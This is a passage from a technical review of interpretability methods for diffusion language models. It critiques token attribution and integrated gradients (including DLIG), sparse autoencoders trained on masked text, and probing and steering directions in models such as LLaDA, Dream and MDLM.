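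A token's share also changes with the order. In the Louvre example, "in" has a probability of 0.7 when everything is masked and 0.9 once "Paris" is visible, so its log-probability is either −0.36 or −0.11. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a perfect model would give every one-at-a-time order the same total probability. Here the totals differ, because writing "Paris" and then "in" gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while starting with "in" gives at most 0.7.

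Real models are inconsistent in the same way. Turok and colleagues had LLaDA answer multiple-choice reading questions from a law school admission test by picking the answer with the highest probability. Accuracy was 60.2% when they computed the probabilities in confidence-first order and 65.1% in left-to-right order.

A deterministic decoding rule makes the log-probability of an answer a single sum again. Turok and colleagues compute it by replaying the generation with a known answer. At each step, the rule chooses positions, and they record the probability of the correct tokens there before revealing them. The rule gives every other order probability zero, so the recorded log-probabilities add up to the exact total. The method covers confidence-first decoding, but not random orders or models that revise visible tokens.

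Turok and colleagues use the replay to evaluate models. Using it for attribution raises the same problem as patching across steps, because removing a prompt word can change the decoding order as well as the predictions. The runs with and without the word should therefore both replay the original order.

### Which question a score answers

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the model score to explain, what to hold fixed, the target output, the generation process, and the features that can receive credit.

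When an autoregressive model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the French words before "noir" help predict it, but "black" accounts for its meaning. On 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the prompt mattered little. When only prompt tokens could receive attribution, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

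Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of attribution for diffusion models, using the prompt "The capital of France is" and the output "Paris" as an example. The prompt is $x$, the final output is $y$, and $z_t$ is an intermediate state. Nguyen numbers the states backwards, so $z_{>t}$ are the states that came before $z_t$.

| Kind of attribution | Question | What can receive credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
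| State-level | What explains the model's prediction at one intermediate state? | Prompt and earlier states | $\log p(z_t \mid x, z_{>t})$ |
| Denoising-stage | Which stage committed the output to "Paris" and not another capital? | Denoising stages | Fall in $\log p(y \mid x)$ after perturbing a stage |
| Prompt-to-output | Which prompt words explain "Paris"? | Prompt | $\log p(y \mid x)$ |

If "Paris" is already visible halfway through denoising, a state-level analysis can attribute the next step mostly to "Paris". A prompt-to-output analysis of the same run might attribute the output to "France" and "capital". Treating the state-level result as an explanation of the whole output would repeat the self-attribution fallacy.

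The evaluation must also match the question. For prompt-to-output attribution, Nguyen recommends removing prompt words and scoring the original output again, because generating a new output would test something else. To evaluate attribution to denoising stages, a researcher has to skip or disturb a stage and run the remaining steps, because there are no tokens to remove.

The generation process, one of Nguyen's five elements, needs more detail. Nguyen describes it only as a chain of states, but two of the three scores use $\log p(y \mid x)$, which depends on the decoding rule. Two researchers could therefore agree on all five elements and still compute different scores. Nguyen's distinctions are also untested on diffusion models, because the one diffusion experiment measures the numerical accuracy of an attribution method.

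### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. A gradient measures how an output responds to a tiny change in the input, so it can miss the effect of a large one. The paper gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x=0$.

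Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

By the chain rule, the sum of the integrands over $i$, each weighted by $x_i - x'_i$, is the rate at which $F$ changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so

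$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x)-F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The method also satisfies several other axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
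- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.

The axioms single out integrated gradients less firmly than Sundararajan and colleagues claimed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe counterexamples and restore uniqueness by adding axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results still fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

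Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where reasonable methods disagree. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, which have values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every order of switching the inputs on one at a time, gives each input half.

### One layer and one step at a time

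Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, extend the method to diffusion models as Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG). They choose a denoising step $t$ and a layer $\ell$, and score a target text by its log-probability at that step:

$$F_t = \sum_i m_i \log p_t(y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the target token at answer position $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the position counts and 0 if not. By default, the target is the answer tokens the model has written by step $t$. A researcher can also supply a fixed target.

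The baseline masks every prompt token and leaves the partly written answer $X_t$ as it is. Running the network with the real prompt $C$ gives activations $a$ at layer $\ell$, and running it with the masked prompt gives $a'$. DLIG integrates along the line between them:

$$\mathrm{DLIG}_t^{(\ell)} = (a-a')\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F_t\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where the layers above $\ell$ recompute the score for each mixture of activations. Adding up the values at position $i$ gives that position's score $s_i$. DLIG is thus ordinary integrated gradients applied to the upper part of the network, and it keeps the axioms. Completeness becomes

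$$\sum_i s_i = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing),$$

with $\varnothing$ for the masked prompt.

Suppose the question is "Where is the Louvre?", the fixed target is "Paris", and the whole answer is still masked. If the score is −5.2 without the question and −1.2 with it, the question raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.6% to 30%. The position scores must then sum to −1.2 − (−5.2) = 4.0. The individual values below are invented.

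| Position | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| the | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Louvre | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| ? | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Answer positions together | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The negative score for "the" means its presence makes "Paris" slightly less likely. The scores add up to 4.0 at every layer, but that total covers all positions, including those of the answer. As attention carries information from the question to the answer, credit also moves to the answer positions. Aswal and Hudelot report only the scores at prompt positions. In their illustrated example, these scores shrink with depth, which could happen even if the prompt mattered just as much to the later layers.

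Scores at deeper layers also reflect positions more than words. Guo and Guo's experiments suggest that a subject's state already contains the wording of the relation after the first layer, so part of the score at "Louvre" may be due to "Where". DiffuGPT-M, the model Aswal and Hudelot use, shares Dream's one-position shift, which Ye and colleagues took from earlier work on adapting autoregressive models. The state at the last prompt token therefore holds the prediction for the first answer token, so that position can score highly in late layers whatever the word is.

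The baseline isn't neutral either, because masking words also raises the mask rate, as in Guo and Guo's traces. Part of the 4.0 may therefore reflect the extra masks. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) show in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that adding masks after the prompt lowered the accuracy of LLaDA's base model by up to 23 percentage points, while adding dots lowered it by at most 3. A different question of the same length would be a better baseline.

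In practice, the integral is a sum over a limited number of points, so completeness holds only approximately. Aswal and Hudelot checked completeness on one short generation with 200 to 1,000 points and found an error below 0.8% at 1,000. Their experiments used only 12 points, a setting the published check doesn't cover. On Steerling-8B, a larger masked diffusion model, Nguyen found that integrated gradients left 72% to 88% of the change in score unexplained with 8 points and 18% to 21% with 256. Nguyen used a different baseline and started at the input embeddings, so DLIG's error could be much smaller.

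### Word senses, graph questions and missing sentences

DiffuGPT-M is a 355-million-parameter model adapted from GPT-2. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) notes that the model can fill gaps in a text without special prompting. Aswal and Hudelot generated each answer in 64 steps and used DLIG to test one hypothesis per task.

| Task | Comparison | Result | p-value |
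|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | Average layer of attribution, Yes / No answers | 7.017 / 7.014 | 0.92 |
| Word senses | Time of commitment, Yes / No answers | 0.073 / 0.271 | < 0.0001 |
| Graph questions | Support on the correct path above chance, right / wrong answers | 0.150 / 0.138 | 0.53 |
| Graph questions | Strength of support per fact token, right / wrong answers | 3.55 / 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Infilling | Attribution to text left / right of the gap | 34.18 / 32.47 | < 0.0001 |
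| Infilling | Chance that a better sentence has more attribution, by step | 0.485 to 0.533 | > 0.07 at every step |

In the word-sense task, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After fine-tuning, it was right on 90.8% of the 250 test pairs with the same meaning but only 36.4% of the 250 with different meanings, because it usually answered Yes. Aswal and Hudelot tested whether the model draws on the prompt at different depths for Yes and No answers, and found no difference. The model did become confident earlier when it answered Yes, but that result comes directly from the output probabilities, not from DLIG.

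The null result on depth is weaker than it looks. At 22.3% of the steps, the prompt had no attribution because the model hadn't written any answer token that could serve as a target. The share was 93% at the first step and below 8% from the middle of the run. Aswal and Hudelot exclude these steps, but the targets at many of the remaining steps may not distinguish the two answers. The full answer is "### Yes." or "### No.", and the sampler reveals its tokens in random order. If only the word Yes or No counted, about half of the steps would have no target. The actual figure of 22.3% implies that many steps score only the "###" marker or the full stop, which are the same in both answers and would make their depths look alike.

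The graph questions list facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus" and ask which of two categories a subject belongs to. The right answer follows from a chain of two to five facts. Of 500 answers, Aswal and Hudelot analyzed 286 successes and 69 failures, leaving out 145 that named the wrong subject or a category that wasn't offered. They computed DLIG for both options and subtracted the wrong option's score from the correct option's, so a positive result means support for the correct option.

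When the model answered correctly, the share of positive support on the correct chain was 0.150 above chance. Random sets of facts of the same size averaged −0.020, with a 95th percentile of 0.075. The share was almost the same when the model answered incorrectly, so Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts even when its answer is wrong.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The last fact in the correct chain names the correct option, so a model that only matched words would also give that fact strong support. The random sets don't control for this, because they match the chain's length but don't necessarily mention the option. Attribution rises along the chain towards the last fact. Repeating the analysis without that fact would show whether the model follows the rest of the chain. In the failures, the facts that the model cited had more support than other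 facts. But where the cited chain and the correct chain diverged, their support did not differ significantly in the 42 usable cases (p = 0.52).

For infilling, the model writes the third sentence of a five-sentence story from the two sentences before it and the two after. Across 1,000 stories, both sides received attribution, so the model uses text to the right of the gap. The left received slightly more, in 57.8% of story-step combinations. That difference is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test counts up to 32 steps from the same story as independent observations.

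Aswal and Hudelot also report that attribution to the context becomes correlated late in denoising with the quality of the sentence, measured by word overlap with the original. But when they split the stories into a better and a worse half, neither half had significantly more attribution at any step, and at the last step the better half had slightly less. A few extreme stories could produce the correlation without a significant difference between the halves.

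### Tokens already on the page

DLIG keeps the partly written answer fixed when it masks the prompt, so it misses any influence the prompt has through tokens written earlier. By the last step of the Louvre example, "in Paris" is visible, and the network can predict "It is" from those two words even with the question masked. DLIG would therefore give the question little credit for "It is", even though the model wrote "Paris" because of the question.

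CAGE corrects the same omission in autoregressive models, and its graph should also work for diffusion models if each token links only to tokens from earlier steps. Tokens filled in the same step need no links, since the network predicts them independently. The graph then has no cycles, and the same matrix formula applies. The graph would still leave out the prompt's effect on the decoding order.

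The default target also grows during generation. In the Louvre example, it is "Paris" after the first step, "in Paris" after the second and the whole answer after the third. A change in a prompt word's score between steps may therefore mean that the model relies on the word differently, or only that the target now includes another token. Dividing the score by the number of tokens, as Aswal and Hudelot do for infilling, doesn't remove the problem, since some tokens depend on the prompt more than others.

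In Aswal and Hudelot's infilling experiments, using the original third sentence as a fixed target raised the correlation between attribution and quality, pooled over all steps, from 0.013 to 0.197. The correlation was present from the first step. The balance also moved from slightly more attribution on the left to 12% more on the right. Aswal and Hudelot suggest that the fixed target inflates the correlation, because a good infill is by definition close to the original sentence.

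The default target also consists of visible tokens, and the network's outputs at those positions are untrained. In one check, Aswal and Hudelot found that the network's top prediction matched the visible token only 78.9% of the time. DLIG's default score therefore measures how well the network reproduces words it can already see, rather than how likely it was to write them.

Scoring each token in the pass that fills its position, while that position is still masked, would solve several of these problems. It would use only outputs that training covers, and it would count each token exactly once. With the decoding order held fixed, the closest counterpart to the autoregressive sum is the total of these scores over all steps. This total would equal the difference between two replayed log-probabilities of the kind that Turok and colleagues compute, one with the prompt and one without.

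Any version of DLIG also needs to be tested against the model's behaviour, because completeness is weak evidence that the scores are useful. On an autoregressive model, Nguyen found that completeness error was only weakly related to how well the scores predicted the effect of removing tokens. Piskorz and colleagues found a similar mismatch between plain gradients and behaviour. Masks had far larger gradients than words in both LLaDA and Dream, but extra masks hurt Dream's accuracy much less than LLaDA's. Aswal and Hudelot report no removal test and recommend confirming DLIG's results with activation patching or causal tracing, which take more compute.

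## Sparse autoencoders trained on partly masked text

The model's state at "Louvre" can combine the museum, the wording of the question and a signal of the mask rate, so a high attribution score there doesn't show what the model used. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split such a state into parts that a person can name. The method carries over to diffusion language models with little new code, but the features an SAE learns depend on the mask rates and positions chosen for its training data.

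### Encoder, decoder and a limit on features

An SAE's encoder turns a residual-stream vector $x$ into a much longer list $h$ of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction one feature adds to the reconstruction, and $b_D$ is an offset that is the same for every input. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. In the SAEs that Zhou and colleagues trained on LLaDA, $x$ has 4,096 coordinates and there are 16,384 features, of which only 32 can be active at once.

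The limit forces the SAE to describe each state compactly. Researchers hope that the most compact description uses the network's own concepts, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and separates four claims: that the features recover the true structure behind the activations, that a description of a feature predicts when it is active, that the network uses the feature in its own computation, and that the feature is useful for some task. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. The survey cites an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A Top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when 20 could be active per input but only 23.4% when 50 could, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

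### Which states to collect

Both main studies draw the mask rate uniformly between 0 and 1, as in LLaDA's training, and use a single dictionary per layer for all mask rates. Wang and colleagues also train SAEs on two autoregressive models for comparison.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | Dream, LLaDA | MDLM, SEDD, Dream, LLaDA |
| Autoregressive comparisons | Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B | None |
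| Features per SAE | About 16,000 | 12,288 to 16,384 |
| Layers per model | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Active features | Six settings per layer | 32 |
| Training data | 150 million tokens | 164 to 328 million states |
| Positions | Masked or visible, in separate SAEs | Not separated |

According to *SharedSAE* (2026), some earlier work on image diffusion trained a separate dictionary for each combination of network block and time step, and other work gave a single dictionary the time step as an extra input. Separate dictionaries can fit each stage closely, but a feature learned at a mask rate of 0.8 has no counterpart in the dictionary for 0.2, so researchers can't follow it through the generation. A shared dictionary solves that problem but may miss features that matter only in a narrow range of mask rates. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the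 general point that the reconstruction loss determines what a dictionary represents, so the mix of mask rates in the training data matters.

Wang and colleagues train two versions at each layer, a Mask-SAE on states at masked positions and an Unmask-SAE on states at visible ones. In LLaDA, the first sees predictions in progress and the second sees known words in context. But the split also changes the mix of mask rates. A text with mask rate $t$ supplies a share $t$ of its positions to the Mask-SAE, so heavily masked texts supply more of its data. If every position counts equally, the average mask rates behind the two sets of states are

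$$\int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3} \;\text{(masked)}, \qquad \int_0^1 t\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3} \;\text{(visible)}.$$

The training procedure that Wang and colleagues describe counts positions equally, so a contrast between a Mask-SAE and an Unmask-SAE may come from the amount of missing text rather than the kind of position. However, their formula for the loss gives each text equal weight, which would remove the difference in the amount of missing text.

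The split has another problem in Dream, because the state at each position predicts the token at the next position. By the same arithmetic, only about two-thirds of the Mask-SAE's states predict a masked token, and about a third of the Unmask-SAE's states do too. Sorting Dream's states by the token they predict would give a cleaner comparison with LLaDA.

### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Wang and colleagues measure how closely the SAE rebuilds a state by its explained variance,

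$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2},$$

where 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The score rises with the number of active features in both diffusion models, and deep layers need more active features than early ones to reach the same score.

A reconstruction can score well and still lose a small component that later layers depend on. The second measure therefore splices the reconstruction into the network in place of the original state, lets the remaining layers run and records the change in the model's loss:

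$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{spliced}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}.$$

Splicing a sparse autoencoder into an autoregressive model usually raises the loss. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it lowers the loss when few features are active. This reduction is absent or much weaker in Qwen.

The lower loss doesn't show that the SAE is faithful, although Wang and colleagues present it as a favourable result. A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. The drop in loss shrinks towards zero as the number of active features grows, so it must come from something that the sparser reconstruction leaves out or distorts.

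Nobody appears to have tested why the SAE lowers the loss. The SAE might remove noise that interferes with later layers. It might also alter the mask-rate signal that Catruna and Radoi found in small diffusion models, which affects how certain the predictions are. In that case the loss could fall while the top predictions stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alongside the loss would help separate the two explanations. Reporting the change at each mask rate would also help, because the average over all rates could hide a gain confined to a narrow range.

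### A dominant channel in LLaDA

Explained variance has a weakness that matters particularly for LLaDA. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that one coordinate of LLaDA's activations, channel 3848, is extremely large through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times the size of the next-largest channel. Unlike an attention sink, it is large at every position. Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture, has channels of comparable size, but a different one dominates in almost every layer.

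Conzelmann and colleagues compare the channel to a constant bias. An SAE can reproduce a constant with the offset $b_D$, without using any features. Suppose a constant channel accounts for 90% of the average squared length of $x$. The offset alone then gives an explained variance of 0.90. If the features recover half of what remains, the score rises to 0.95, even though the SAE has captured only half of the variation between states. The usual definition of explained variance subtracts the mean from $x$ first and would give 0.50. High scores in LLaDA's early layers may therefore be weak evidence about the features.

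The channel is nevertheless essential to the model. On a small subset of GSM8K, setting it to zero lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 83% to 0% and made the model repeat single words such as "buy". Removing Llama's largest channel lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Conzelmann and colleagues call the channel an indispensable carrier of information, but zeroing a large, nearly constant value also pushes every state far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Replacing the channel's value with its average would show whether its variation carries information about the text.

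Channel 3848 also makes LLaDA's early layers look almost identical. Their cosine similarity stays close to 1 even between layers more than 15 apart, but falls when the calculation excludes the channel. The channel therefore probably inflates the similarity that Zhong and colleagues measured between adjacent layers. Even without it, LLaDA's layers are more alike than Llama's, and pruning usually harms LLaDA less when more of the deleted weights come from early layers. Zhong and colleagues' layer removals showed that this doesn't make whole layers dispensable.

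To look for a cause, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their objective. Average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the autoregressive one. Among the last four, it was 0.787 in the diffusion model and 0.829 in the autoregressive one. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* concludes, in the abstract of its conference version, that this isolates the diffusion objective as the cause. The experiment supports that conclusion for the redundancy but not for the dominant channel, which the small diffusion model lacks. Such outliers normally appear only in much larger models, so testing their cause would require repeating the experiment at a larger scale.

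Dream's layers have nearly the same similarity pattern as those of Qwen, the model it started from, and this pattern differs from LLaDA's. Splicing into Dream's early layers also lowers the loss, so LLaDA's dominant channel can't be the general explanation of this effect.

### Giving the features names

To find out what a feature represents, Wang and colleagues show a language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask for a one-sentence description. A judge model then uses the description to predict which passages in an unmarked set activate the feature. The accuracy of those predictions is the interpretability score. Each of the four published examples has 14 test passages, 4 of which activate the feature.

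| Description | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The letters "ht", as in HTS or Mehta | 100% |
| The Internet of Things | 93% |
| Single-letter variables in mathematical notation | 71% |
| The letter "e", alone or inside a word | 29% |

A judge that always predicted no activation would score 10 out of 14, or 71%, so the third feature's description does no better than an empty one on this measure. For the letter "e", the judge predicted that all 14 passages would activate the feature, because the description fits almost any English text. Wang and colleagues give no average over all the features they tested, so we can't tell from these examples how common good descriptions are.

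The examples also all highlight readable words. But a Mask-SAE is trained on positions that contain [MASK], where a feature might represent a word the model predicts, a type of gap or the general lack of context. To interpret such a feature, the judge would need both the masked text the model received and the word that belonged in the gap. Otherwise it can't distinguish a feature that detects a word from one that predicts it.

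Even good descriptions of the features would not show whether the network learned them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. Some of what an SAE finds is already in the input tokens, and a random network passes it along. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random network.

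Zhou and colleagues name features by applying the unembedding to each feature's direction, as the logit lens does with a whole state. For one MDLM feature that is more active on sports news than business news, this gives "midfield", "winger" and "Championship". For another, almost as strong, it gives "anooga", "ickets" and "Sorceress". The second feature may still be meaningful, because the unembedding alone also did badly in their logit-lens test on MDLM and may be a poor way to read this model's features.

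### The same features in another model

If instruction tuning leaves a model's features mostly intact, researchers can reuse SAEs trained on the base model. Wang and colleagues tested this on Dream by training one set of Mask-SAEs on the base model and another on the instruction-tuned model, then splicing each into the tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets changed the loss by almost the same amount. At layer 27, the last, the base model's SAE did worse. The gap there was also large when they measured the loss on 30-token answers written by the tuned model.

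The dictionaries seem to fail only when moved from the base model to the tuned one. When spliced into the base model, both sets changed the loss by similar amounts across the layers. Tuning may add directions to the last layer without removing the old ones, so that a dictionary learned after tuning covers both models. However, similar loss shows only that both dictionaries preserve what the model needs. A base-model feature could still respond to different passages after tuning, and checking its description on the tuned model would reveal that.

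Zhou and colleagues compared features across separately trained models and concluded that the training objective shapes features more than the architecture does. They matched each of the 50 strongest features in MDLM to the most similar feature in another model. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08 for SEDD, which shares MDLM's architecture but not its objective. It was 0.23 for Dream and 0.15 for LLaDA, which share the objective but not the architecture.

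The comparison doesn't support the conclusion. Nothing makes two separately trained networks store the same concept in the same direction, even if their objectives are identical, so comparing their raw directions should give a result close to chance, and it does. Cosines between random directions in MDLM's 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, and the largest of 50 such cosines averages about 0.08. For Dream and LLaDA, whose states have different numbers of dimensions, Zhou and colleagues first converted each direction into vocabulary scores, which are comparable because words mean the same thing in both models. MDLM and SEDD share a vocabulary, so the same conversion would let all three comparisons use the same method.

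### Features at different mask rates

A shared dictionary is most useful if its features behave consistently as the model fills in the text. Zhou and colleagues checked this on MDLM with features that distinguish positive from negative film reviews, or sports from business news. They measured each feature's effect size, the difference between its average activity on the two kinds of text divided by its typical spread. They then recalculated it in five noise ranges, corresponding to mask rates of roughly 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.

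They measured each feature's stability by dividing the standard deviation of its five effect sizes by their mean. One sentiment feature had effect sizes between 0.082 and 0.099 in all five ranges, a variation of about 6%. Another rose from 0.007 on nearly clean text to 0.170 on nearly masked text, a variation of roughly 80%. The table gives the share of the 20 strongest features whose variation stayed below each of two limits. The last column covers the 50 strongest.

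| Attribute | Layer | Variation below 15% | Variation below 25% | Stronger under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | 25% | 65% | 54% |
| | 6 | 25% | 70% | 48% |
| | 7 | 50% | 80% | 44% |
| Topic | 5 | 60% | 80% | 28% |
| | 6 | 20% | 70% | 26% |
| | 7 | 60% | 90% | 26% |

Most of the features are therefore moderately stable. Zhou and colleagues also state that feature activations vary by less than 15% across noise levels. This claim is too strong, because only 20% to 60% of the features meet that limit, and they measured effect sizes, not activations. The selection also favours stable features, since a feature that works only at high mask rates has a low average effect and is less likely to make the top 20. The analysis covers one small model, and the proportions could differ in LLaDA or Dream.

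In Zhou and colleagues' results, about three-quarters of topic features weaken as more text is masked. This conflicts with their suggestion that features that strengthen as text is masked capture broad properties such as topic, which the model can infer from a few words, while those that weaken capture finer details. A simpler explanation is that many of these topic features respond to particular words, such as team names, which masking removes.

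They also compared how active the same kinds of feature were at masked and visible positions during generation. They scored each feature by dividing its average activity at masked positions by the sum of its averages at masked and visible positions, so a score above 0.5 means the feature was more active at masked positions. Early in MDLM's generations, topic features scored between about 0.55 and 0.80. Sentiment features started at about 0.10 in layer 5 but about 0.65 in layer 7. In Dream, all the features stayed near 0.5 for the first three-quarters of generation.

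Zhou and colleagues call scores above 0.5 anticipatory because they think the model is already representing what it will write. But a feature could also be more active at [MASK] regardless of the topic of the finished text. Their analysis can't rule this out because it keeps only generated texts that clearly have the target attribute. If the sports features were just as active at masks in texts that ended up being about business, they wouldn't be anticipating the topic.

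### Following features through denoising

Wang and colleagues used their SAEs to compare decoding orders. At each denoising step $k$ and position $i$, they listed the strongest features, $F_{k,i}$, and measured the overlap with the previous step:

$$S_{k,i} = \frac{|F_{k,i}\cap F_{k-1,i}|}{|F_{k,i}\cup F_{k-1,i}|}.$$

If each list has ten features and they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Before the loop fills a position, high overlap means that the position's representation has settled. After the loop fills it, the average of $1-S_{k,i}$ over the remaining steps measures how far the representation drifts while the token stays the same, a drift that has no equivalent in an autoregressive model.

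They ran Dream on 800 GSM8K questions, with 128 steps and one token per step.

| Decoding order | Accuracy | Features before filling | Features after filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | Change little | Drift little |
| Largest gap between the top two tokens first | 56% | Change early, then settle | Keep drifting in deep layers |
| Lowest entropy first | 59% | Change early, then settle | Keep drifting in deep layers |

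Wang and colleagues conjecture that these patterns could help in designing better decoding orders. The evidence is weak because it is a correlation over only three orders, and the last two both favour confident predictions, have similar accuracy and produce similar patterns. The study in effect compares random order with confidence-first order, so any property that differs between the two would correlate with accuracy just as well.

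The orders also produce different text. Random order has 8% accuracy, so many of its answers may be incoherent, and their features may change little because the words never form a solution. Replaying the same finished answer in each order, as Turok and colleagues do to compute probabilities, would hold the text constant. Comparing right and wrong answers within the lowest-entropy runs would hold the ordering rule constant, and 800 questions provide several hundred of each.

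Part of the change may come from the SAE itself. A Top-K SAE uses the same number of features for a mask in an empty answer as for a word in a finished sentence. When a state contains little information, weak features fill the remaining places, and tiny changes can reorder them. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest feature at each position mostly stays the same from step to step under all three orders, which suggests that much of the turnover is among weaker features. Weighting the overlap by feature strength would reduce this effect.

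A feature can also drop off the list while the information it represented remains. SAEs often split one concept over several features. Often, too, a specialised feature takes over part of a general one's role, which is called absorption. For example, if a feature for prices replaces a general feature for numbers as Dream fills in a price, the overlap falls even though the model still represents a number. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that absorption persists even with a training method meant to reduce it, and that probes trained on SAE features still generalise less well than probes trained on the original activations.

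Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing SAE results with simpler methods that use the original activations. Here, that would mean plotting the cosine similarity of Dream's raw states between steps under each order. If those curves separated the orders as well as the SAE overlap scores do, the SAE would be needed only to identify what changed. The overlap scores don't identify that, because they count features without regard to their meaning.

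## Probes and steering: which position to read and which steps to change

To find a probe or steering direction, a researcher picks a concept, collects texts with and without it, and looks for a direction in the residual stream that separates the two groups. A sparse autoencoder instead finds features without using labels, and the researcher then has to work out what each one means. When using probes and steering on a diffusion language model, the researcher also has to decide which position to read and which denoising steps to change. In an autoregressive model, the causal mask largely settles which position to read.

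### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe gives a residual-stream vector $h$ the score

$$p(\text{concept}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the scores match the labels. The difference-in-means direction needs no training. It is the average state on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it:

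$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the model's states during generation, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a state has only two coordinates, and the concept raises the first by 1 on average but doesn't change the second. Within each group of states, with and without the concept, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference in means is (1, 0). If the states are normally distributed, the best probe points along (2.8, −2.2). The probe reads the concept better because it uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, but steering along it also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

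This may be why difference-in-means directions usually steer better. Zhou and colleagues tried both kinds on MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA and Dream, and used classifiers to measure how strongly the generated texts showed the target sentiment, topic or style. Difference-in-means directions gave more control in every model except MDLM. They also gave lower perplexity in all four, meaning that the texts were more probable under a separate language model.

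### Reading before the request

Researchers usually read both kinds of direction at the last token of the prompt. In an autoregressive model, this is the only prompt position whose state can depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first word of its answer there. Reading only this position also gives one vector per prompt, whatever its length.

A chat template puts fixed tokens before and after each request. Under a causal mask, the tokens before the request cannot attend to it, so their states are identical for every request. At these positions, the difference in means between any two sets of requests is exactly zero, and a probe can do no better than always guessing the more common label.

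Bidirectional attention removes this limit. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, for example, reports that in LLaDA-family models a direction related to refusal is present at template tokens both before and after the request.

The wider choice of positions also makes comparisons harder to control. The state at any prompt token can depend on the partly written answer, so a probe applied midway through denoising may detect what the model has already written instead of what the user asked. Applying the probe while the answer is still fully masked avoids this problem. The two groups of texts being compared still need the same number of masks. Otherwise, the direction found by comparing them may partly encode the mask rate, which Catruna and Radoi found is represented in the residual stream of small diffusion models.

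### Gemma's directions in DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues asked whether DiffusionGemma's reasoning is less transparent than an autoregressive model's. A related question is whether probes and steering directions fitted on Gemma 4 still work after the model was converted to diffusion.

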